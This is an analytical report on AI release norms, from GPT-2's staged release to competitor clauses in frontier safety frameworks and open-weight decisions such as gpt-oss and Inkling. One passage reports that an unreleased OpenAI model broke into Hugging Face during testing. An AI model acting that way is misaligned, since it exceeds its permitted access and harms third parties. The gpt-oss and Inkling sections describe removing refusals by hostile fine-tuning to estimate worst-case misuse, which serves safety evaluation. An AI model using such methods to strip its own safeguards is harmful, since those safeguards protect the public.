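
| Developer | What it did in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Promised in May not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did | It had borrowed a lot from GPT-2, so going first would be unfair |
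| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | In May, gave the largest model only to researchers who asked; published it in September | At first, to avoid upsetting worried colleagues; later, because similar models were public |
| AI21 Labs | Followed OpenAI's release schedule | Respect for OpenAI's concerns, though it thought them exaggerated |
| NVIDIA (Megatron) | In August, published the training code but not the weights | To avoid bad publicity, according to Cameron |
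| Brown students (OpenGPT-2) | Published the weights in August | Copying was easy, and the model could help with detection |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | Published the weights in September | Reproducible science, help for defenders, and doubts that scientists can regulate themselves |

OpenAI's decision clearly influenced other groups, since several held back even though they disagreed with it about the danger. They did so mostly out of courtesy and concern for their reputations. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought that keeping such models from researchers was the greater danger, but he held back the largest version from the public because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way". Waiting a few months required little sacrifice, and Hugging Face expected the wait to be short. These motives could support a delay, but a strong commercial or scientific reason to publish would probably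 have outweighed them.

Grover also shows how one release can lead to another. When the team published its largest model in September, it explained that several other large language models were now public and that adding one more would do little harm. This was an early use of the exception for comparable models. If Cameron's account is right, the same reasoning then had some effect on OpenAI.

Salesforce went furthest in defending its decision. Before releasing CTRL, it consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups. The nonprofit's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions to consider, such as why it might, a year later, regret publishing. They did not recommend release, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential. Shevlane considers the exercise theatrical. Even so, Salesforce evidently thought it needed to justify publishing a model,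 in a field where researchers routinely released their software.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could download a model similar to the full GPT-2. He attributes the failures largely to the structure of AI research. Companies can review their employees' papers and block publication, and they have lawyers and press officers who worry about controversy. Universities have little power to review or block their researchers' papers. GPT-2 was also cheap enough for students to reproduce with a sponsor's help, so withholding it required a very large group to cooperate.

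The thesis contains less evidence on how long OpenAI's influence lasted. Google withheld the weights of a chatbot in January 2020, and Microsoft did the same with a 17-billion-parameter language model soon afterwards. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to concern about the risks of text generation. But he worked for OpenAI and had an interest in seeing its influence, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers responsible. Both companies may have had other reasons for withholding the weights.

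### After 2019

In June 2020 OpenAI announced that it would offer GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API and keep the weights private. One employee told Shevlane that the idea followed up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2". The API gave OpenAI far more control than staged release had. GPT-3 also needed more than a hundred times as much computation to train as GPT-2, so most students could not have trained a copy. But the API was OpenAI's first commercial product, so from then on keeping weights private was weaker evidence that the company was concerned about safety.

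Leahy moved towards open release. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that set out to build open alternatives to GPT-3, and in 2021 the group published GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI argued that researchers outside a few rich companies needed their own large models to study how to make such models safe. It also argued that well-funded organisations could already build them, so keeping them from everyone else would do little to prevent misuse.

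Leahy's later decision to publish a larger model than the one he had withheld is compatible with what he wrote in 2019, although it looks like a reversal. He had asked researchers to respect one another's safety concerns and accept delays, and had not claimed that large models should stay private permanently. Still, he was the best-known convert to OpenAI's norm, so his decision to publish means the norm cannot have been a firm rule against release.

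Five years later, Clark (2024), who had left OpenAI and joined Anthropic, looked back on the decision in *Import AI 375*. He reported that the misuses OpenAI predicted did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far been less significant than he had expected. He regretted that OpenAI had not run more experiments to support its warnings. For instance, it had tested how people responded to synthetic news articles, but not whether GPT-2 could impersonate someone online.

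He also doubted that anyone could have contained the technology. Using deliberately high estimates, he calculated that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen from $100,000 in 2019 to $500 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at about $20. Such a large fall in cost limits what any delay can achieve, although a few months can still help if people use them to prepare.

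Clark's most damaging criticism was his suspicion that withholding GPT-2 led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Shevlane's interviews partly support him. The mystique of the withheld model attracted Leahy, and both the Grover team and the Brown students built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted. Some copies would probably have appeared anyway, since Google was giving away computing power to promote its chips and other laboratories were already working on similar models.

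Even if withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, more copies did not necessarily mean more misuse. Withholding also delayed public access, since anyone could have had the full model six months before OpenGPT-2 appeared if OpenAI had published everything in February. The larger risk was to OpenAI's credibility, because GPT-2 went on to cause little visible harm. Neither the interviews nor Clark's essay measures whether researchers took the company's later warnings less seriously.

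Only a limited precedent survived. In August 2019 a commentator told MIT Technology Review that people would come to see staged release "as an alternative option", and to some extent they did. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt at a gradual process but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare. OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It learned from the early stages that people were using CLIP to steer image generators, a use it had not thought much about beforehand.

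The withholding of GPT-2 was not followed by a general rule against publishing powerful models. Cameron had predicted in 2020 that within two years it would look very odd that researchers had ever released everything as open source. EleutherAI published a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022, though by then several leading companies were keeping their largest language models private. Those companies might have done so without OpenAI's example, because the models had become expensive to train and profitable to sell. Separating the influence of GPT-2 from those pressures would require knowing what the same companies would have done if OpenAI had published the full model in February 2019.

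## Do capability thresholds stay credible if a rival's release can lower them?

When the Grover team published its largest model in September 2019, it argued that one more release would do little harm because similar models were already public. By October 2025, six large AI companies had written versions of this argument into their safety frameworks. A capability threshold is a promise about models that don't exist yet, so it is useful only if outsiders expect the company to keep it. If the promise weakens whenever another developer releases a comparable model, outsiders must also guess what the least careful developer will do.

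### The clauses of October 2025

Williams and colleagues found competitor clauses, or looser comparisons with other available models and tools, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The table gives the terms as of October 2025. Companies often revise these documents, and Anthropic has since replaced its clause.

| Company | Trigger | What the company may do | Conditions |
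|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | Another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this | Adjust its safeguards for that capability | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm; public acknowledgement; safeguards still more protective than the rival's, with information to support that claim |
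| Google DeepMind | Its model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security | Lower the recommended security level | None in the clause |
| Meta | The catastrophe in question would happen even without Meta's model | Treat the model as below the "critical" threshold | None in the definition |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already provide some of the capability | Take this into account when it rates the model | None in the clause |
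| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | Treat the model as below the threshold | None in the definition |

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their clauses as exceptions. The company admits that its model crosses the threshold, then explains why it is applying weaker safeguards. Meta includes the comparison with other models in the threshold itself. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that "would not occur without this particular model". If a public model would help just as much with an attack, Meta's model doesn't cross the threshold, and Meta has no exception to announce. An outsider who learns that a Meta model fell below the threshold therefore can't tell whether it was harmless or could help with an attack as much as a public model could.

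Meta's definition also has a gap when two dangerous models appear at about the same time. Suppose Meta and a rival have each finished a model that could enable the same attack. Each company can say the attack would be possible without its own model, so neither model is uniquely enabling, even though the attack would be impossible if both companies withheld their models. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition.

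Amazon's wording is the vaguest. Amazon gives internet search as its example of an existing tool, and the GovAI researchers conclude only that other AI models might count too. Microsoft explicitly mentions open-weight models, but as one consideration in a broader assessment.

Some of the exceptions became broader with each revision. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting government authorities. Thirteen months later, the policy allowed this if a rival had inadequate safeguards and posed a serious risk. When the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belonged, described the clauses in a June 2025 report, Google's clause compared its models with widely available ones that had "not demonstrably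 caused or contributed to severe risks". By September, the clause compared them with any public model that had weaker security. Google DeepMind also made its framework less dependent on rivals by removing a line that had made adoption conditional on other organisations adopting similar rules.

These clauses mostly concern filters, monitoring and protection against theft. Google DeepMind's is the only one of the six that mentions publishing weights. It allows lower security if the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Applying a competitor clause to weights is riskier than applying it to a hosted model, because a company that misjudges a rival can tighten its filters again but cannot recall published weights.

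OpenAI's conditions would make it hard to use the clause this way. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model with High hacking capability. OpenAI could offer an equally capable model through its own servers with fairly weak filters and still be more protective than the rival. If it published the weights instead, users could remove its safeguards as easily as the rival's, so OpenAI would struggle to show that its release was more protective. A strict reading of the clause therefore favours withholding even after a rival has published. The clause still drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

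### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main justification was that one developer cannot control the total risk. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge before any rival's release had forced it to choose.

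The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, but its unilateral plan still has some force. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections. These include filters on dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, and security for the weights. Nobody can enforce such filters on weights that anyone can download, so this commitment rules out publishing the weights of these models. It contains no exception for cases where a rival has already published a comparable model.

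An appendix on competitors has replaced the old competitor clause. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
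| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The appendix lets a careful rival raise Anthropic's standards, whereas the old clause let a careless one lower them. But neither commitment to delay applies if a rival publishes the weights of a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, because Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead and its competitors would not all have strong protections. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as an April 2026 revision made explicit, but it has not promised to do so.

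On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to do so because it had found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Neither event involved a rival releasing something dangerous, so the announcement gives little indication of what OpenAI will do with its competitor clause, one of the newer parts of the document.

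OpenAI kept using the old framework after the announcement. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, used it to classify Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning could continue, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. Until OpenAI replaces the clause, a rival's release can still lower OpenAI's requirements, subject to the four conditions in the table.

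### How standards erode

Williams and colleagues argue that comparison with competitors can weaken standards even if every company assesses its rivals correctly. One danger is a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the baseline. A single defector can then lead all the others to lower their safeguards at about the same time because they fear a competitive disadvantage. The other danger is what they call a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company makes a small addition to risk that looks reasonable in isolation, but nobody tracks the total as these additions accumulate.

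The baseline can move even if every company follows its own framework. Under its framework, Meta considers the benefits of a model that falls below the critical threshold, and may therefore release it with fewer protections. Microsoft could then count that model as an available tool, and Google DeepMind could count it as a public model with weak security.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used. As developers move towards post-AI baselines, each new model can look safe compared with those already available, even as the cumulative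 risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that is at most 5% riskier than the riskiest public one, and each release uses the full allowance. After n releases, the riskiest public model is 1.05ⁿ times as risky as at the start. The fifth release would be about 28% riskier than the starting point, so a fixed cap of 25% above that point would block it.

| Release | Added risk, compared with the riskiest public model | Added risk, compared with the start | Decision under the fixed cap |
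|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% | Allow |
| 4th | 5% | 22% | Allow |
| 5th | 5% | 28% | Refuse |
| 10th | 5% | 63% | Refuse |

Someone who saw only the second column would read the same reassuring figure ten times. The relative rule also doesn't limit how quickly companies can release models. If six companies each released two models a year, they would reach the tenth release in ten months.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival should prevent this kind of creep, because each new model would have to be less risky than the one that triggered the exception. This works only if OpenAI can measure the difference in risk. Suppose developers aim to be 5% safer than the riskiest public model but overestimate that model's risk by 10%. Their models will then be 4.5% riskier than that model (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). After ten such releases, each measured against the last, the total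 increase in risk is 55%.

Random mistakes would not cancel out either. Because the comparison is always with the riskiest public model, mistakes can only raise the baseline. If five of ten developers overestimated the baseline by 10% and the other five underestimated it by 10%, the overestimates would raise it by about 25%. The underestimates would lead to safer releases, but the riskiest public model would still be available.

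Companies are likely to misjudge a rival's model because they have trouble measuring even their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections without establishing whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues note that a rival may exaggerate its model's abilities in announcements and keep some of its safeguards secret. They add that companies may overrate their own protections and underrate those of others, which would lead them to overestimate a rival's risk more often than they underestimate it.

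Some of these difficulties are smaller when the rival has published its weights. Outsiders can test the model for as long as they like, and they know that users can remove most of its safeguards. Its capability is still uncertain, and even AISI's careful tests of GLM-5.2 gave different results for short and long tasks. A competitor clause is therefore easier to defend when the rival's model is open-weight than when it is hosted, although publishing weights in return, which the clause might justify, is harder to undo.

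### The case for an exception

Suppose a reckless developer publishes a model 40% above the starting point in the example, and a more careful company has a model 30% above it. The fixed cap forbids the company from releasing its model, although anyone can already download a more dangerous one. Withholding the safer model protects nobody directly, and people who would have used it may use the riskier one instead. For harms such as bad medical advice, enforcing the cap could make things worse.

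European transport regulation has a principle similar to the competitor clauses. It is called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", and requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues mention this precedent but doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. GAMAB compares a new system with the state of the art, while a competitor clause can compare it with the worst product on the market.

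Safeguards also take money and computing power that a careless rival could put into better models. OpenAI's new monitoring runs classifiers on every token (a word or part of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimates that this takes roughly 20% more computing power. But this monitoring would be worth having whatever rivals do, because it catches dangerous behaviour by OpenAI's own agents. The argument for an exception better fits measures whose only purpose is to keep a capability away from misusers who can get it elsewhere.

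A rule that is too burdensome can also fail without anyone announcing it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may be unable to sustain a fixed standard unless the rest of the industry adopts it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. The public would then get a misleading picture of the risk. A company that can admit its model is dangerous without having to stop has less reason to slant its test results.

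Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the company could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He also felt that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety efforts.

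A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change. The record partly supports this. Version 2.1 opened with a commitment that mentioned no exception, but the policy had included a competitor clause since October 2024. Readers who relied on the opening summary had good reason to feel misled. An exception can make a promise more credible only if people know about it when they decide how much to trust the promise.

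It helps to put numbers on the claim that an honest exception is more credible. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a rival publishes a comparable model before a developer reaches its next threshold. Observers think the developer would keep an absolute rule against publishing 95% of the time if no rival had published, but only 20% of the time if one had. The chance that it keeps the rule is then

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.50

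If the rule allows publication after a rival's release, the developer might keep its word 95% of the time, whether or not a rival releases a model. This promise is much more believable than an absolute rule, but it commits the developer to less. The absolute rule leads to withholding after a rival's release in 12% of cases (0.6 × 0.2), while the rule with an exception need not lead to any such withholding.

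Defenders of competitor clauses can argue that withholding weights in those 12% of cases achieves little, because it stops no direct misuse. Opponents can argue that these are the cases in which restraint sets a precedent. The disagreement is mostly about the value of that precedent, and making the promise more honest does not resolve it. An exception that allowed weaker safeguards on hosted models but still barred publishing the weights would keep most of the gain in honesty and weaken the precedent less.

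### Does withholding afterwards restore credibility?

If a developer with a competitor clause keeps its weights private after a rival publishes a comparable model, observers learn that it does not relax its policy at the first opportunity, but only if they know the clause applied. A developer that says nothing may have concluded that the rival's model was not really comparable and followed its ordinary rule. To get credit for restraint, it would have to say publicly that it could have used the clause.

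Even then, a company that behaves well when this requires little sacrifice may not do so when the sacrifice is large. As a precaution, Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 before it was sure that its policy required this. Nine months later, it dropped its pledge to pause. Anyone who had taken the earlier decision as evidence that Anthropic would stop development unilaterally would have been wrong.

In the revision, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it was already using as part of the plan it intends to follow regardless of competitors, but dropped its promise to pause for safeguards it had not yet developed. One company's revision is thin evidence, but it suggests that measures already in use survive better than promises about the future. A company that has built its business around hosted access may therefore find it easier to keep withholding weights than one that has only promised to.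 Another possible explanation is that Anthropic kept the commitments that were easiest to meet.

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 also gives mixed evidence. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. So a company whose framework contains a competitor clause will sometimes accept a disadvantage without knowing what its rivals are doing. However, the pause followed a series of incidents with OpenAI's own agents, so the company was partly protecting itself. The only private benefit of withholding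 weights that have a public match is protecting sales.

Around the start of December, OpenAI cited the pause in a call for shared standards under which developers that take more precautions would not be at a disadvantage. Restraint in general could plausibly follow this pattern. A company accepts a disadvantage for a while, cannot be sure others are doing the same, and asks for a common rule. If none follows, the company remains under pressure to revise its own rule, and the pressure grows each time someone else publishes a comparable model. Withholding after a rival's release is then more likely to delay a revision than to prevent one. The delay is useful if other developers or governments use it to agree on something more lasting.

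### Writing a better rule

Anthropic's current policy contains a partial remedy for the baseline problem. Its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic also undertakes to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to what other companies' models already do. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and uses marginal risk to help justify going ahead, it must explain

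- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors,
- how the comparison affected its decision,
- what benefits it expects from continuing,
- and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument that "others are doing it too" plays a major role, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot approve the report without explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic briefs on its safety work. Anthropic therefore requires more scrutiny when this argument is used, whereas under Meta's definition the same consideration can remove a model from the critical category.

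Reporting both kinds of risk would make the creep in the earlier example visible, because the tenth developer would have to publish the 63% next to the 5%. Chen and Alaga similarly recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. But a company can publish an alarming number and release the model anyway. Anthropic also has to give the extra explanation only when it judges for itself that industry-wide risk is high, and outside review of a report is required only in some circumstances.

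The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make this workable. That would discourage a company from being the first to cut its standards, but it would do little once one had, because the baseline would have fallen.

OpenAI's December proposal would give all developers the same thresholds, which is meant to remove the need for competitor clauses. Each developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models passed the next threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which Leahy used to compare his copy with GPT-2. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses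 gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in September OpenAI had also called for international standards with agreed baselines for safeguards, and for discussions covering both open and closed models. If the thresholds did not bind developers of open-weight models, the original problem would remain.

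The rules differ most clearly in the example's hard case, where the riskiest public model is 40% above the starting point and a developer's model is 30% above it.

| Rule | May the developer publish the weights? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 25% | No | Gives up the model's benefits for no direct protection |
| At most 5% riskier than the riskiest public model | Yes, and even a model at 47% would pass | The baseline can rise with every release |
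| Less risky than the riskiest public model | Yes | One defector resets the baseline, and so can mistakes |
| Any of these, with both kinds of risk reported | Depends on the rule | Publicity alone may not change the decision |
| Exception only for steps the developer can reverse | No, but it may relax the safeguards on a hosted version | Open-weight users get nothing, and hosted misuse may rise |

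None of the six frameworks contains the last rule, though OpenAI's conditions come close. The rule would let a company respond to competition without pretending that a rival's release changed nothing. It would also limit the damage from a mistaken comparison, because the company could restore its safeguards once it discovered the mistake. The company would still lose whatever it hoped to gain from open release, and researchers and defenders who need to run the model themselves would lose the benefits of open release too. A developer that thought these losses large and the precedent weak would have good reason to reject the rule, but it could say so in its framework before a rival's release made the exception convenient.

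## How have developers decided when comparable weights were already public?

Between August 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta each published the weights of a language model after comparing it with models that anyone could already download. A few years earlier, Meta and OpenAI had kept two models that imitate people's voices private, even though other developers offered similar tools.

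| Model | Already public | What the developer tested | Reason given | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking | Biology and hacking skills after hostile fine-tuning | Below OpenAI's High threshold, and little advance on open models in biology | Published the weights |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | Open models of similar or greater dangerous capability | Many kinds of misuse, with four outside testers, and dangerous skills after removing refusals | No material risk beyond existing open models | Published the weights |
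| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B, Kimi K3 | Biology and chemistry | Similar to open models of its size and weaker than larger ones | Published the weights |
| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | YourTTS, an open-weight model | Speech quality, and whether a classifier could detect its output | Risk of misuse | Published a paper and kept the model and code private |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | XTTS-v2, an open-weight model, and hosted services | Use by a small group of partners | Risk of misuse, and time for society to prepare | Offered a limited hosted preview |

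### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to launch gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch to allow more safety tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes him as saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger version to reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

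Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one further. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without making it less capable.

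For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist material to practise on. This included laboratory procedures in which gpt-oss had to find errors that the researchers had inserted using another OpenAI model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to recover a hidden piece of text.

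In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but mostly by small margins.

| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
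| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Better than all three, by a statistically significant margin |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Knowledge of pathogens, virology and molecular biology | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 on average |

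The TroubleshootingBench result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that similar models were already public. Scientists wrote the test's questions from procedures used in their own laboratories and not available online, so a model could not simply have memorised the answers. Even before the hostile fine-tuning, gpt-oss beat the other open models on this test. It still scored below 36.4%, the score OpenAI used to represent a strong human expert. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, but would not significantly advance the frontier.

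The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so the comparison was not quite like for like. They point out that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models, so gpt-oss's real lead was probably smaller than it looks. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were fairly small and their software for running it as an agent was simple.

In hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, its own closed model, so its argument about comparable public models applied only to biology. Its case for publishing was instead that gpt-oss wasn't capable enough at hacking to be very dangerous. OpenAI considered o3 well below High, and the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model could break into any of the five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that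 gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching for flaws in private might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not easily do so.

### A moving target

While deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1. Other developers then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that these were capable enough that gpt-oss would make no significant difference. If OpenAI had decided before those releases, it would have had to argue that gpt-oss's lead of three to five points over DeepSeek R1 was insignificant.

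In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, concede that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible. But they object that it is "based on a moving target", depends on the company's internal framework and lacks external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

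The criticism is right about the comparison with other models, because the next developer could add the DeepSeek and Alibaba releases to its baseline even though nobody had publicly shown that they were safe. It is less convincing about the overall decision, because OpenAI had also found that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold, which does not rise when a rival releases weights.

The complaint about oversight is also mostly fair, because outside reviewers could only advise and OpenAI made the decision itself. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. This improved the tests. For example, OpenAI added a test of unpublished laboratory procedures, so the awkward TroubleshootingBench result came partly from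 outside review.

Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, but they also warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels, so developers should consider absolute risk too. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes shared standards that would set stricter release conditions for more capable models. OpenAI's warning is an argument for such standards, though the company didn't propose an industry-wide limit with it.

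### Thinking Machines' Inkling

Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Public models were also the baseline for judging Inkling. The company withheld the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, and then published those too.

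The company explains its reasoning in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Because neither model was among the most capable at the frontier, it mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. It tested them in three ways:

- Its own evaluations covered weapons-related science and hacking, other harmful requests, and harmful combinations of text, images and audio in 17 languages.
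- Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested dangerous scientific and hacking capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
- A fine-tuning study trained both models to comply with harmful requests and then repeated the tests of dangerous capabilities.

In its own evaluations, the company found both models comparable to other open-weight models. The outside testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed. Where comparing safeguards was more relevant, they found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking.

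The fine-tuning study appears narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to stop refusing, but not training them to get better at biology or hacking. This may matter less than it seems, since Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their gains in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Still, an attacker might get more out of Inkling than Thinking Machines did in these tests. Outsiders also have little to check, because the post contains no scores, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

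Comparing safeguards is a weak standard for conversations about suicide, because the harm grows with the number of people a model reaches, as it does with bad medical advice.

Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling could make such capabilities easier to use by accepting images and sound, being easy to customise or being more accessible. The company concluded that Inkling did not meaningfully broaden access, because people could already download models of comparable or greater strength.

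That doesn't quite follow, since a new model can be easier to run than the existing ones, but the size of the Inkling models makes it plausible. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and Inkling-Small has 276 billion. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, their weights would take up about 490 and 140 gigabytes, far more than the memory of most home computers.

Thinking Machines had several reasons to publish its weights. It argues that open weights let people inspect and change the choices a developer made in training, and that without strong open models a few laboratories would hold most of the expertise. It also has a business interest in openness, because it sells Tinker, a service for customising models. Axios reports that the company is focusing on customisation rather than beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

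Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models near the frontier. It proposes widening access in stages, from a hosted service to hosted fine-tuning and eventually to open weights, but only when the evidence supports each step. It could therefore hold back a future model, perhaps until defenders had used early access to fix weaknesses. The company has not yet decided what evidence would justify each step or how to measure whether society is ready.

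### Meta's Muse Glimmer

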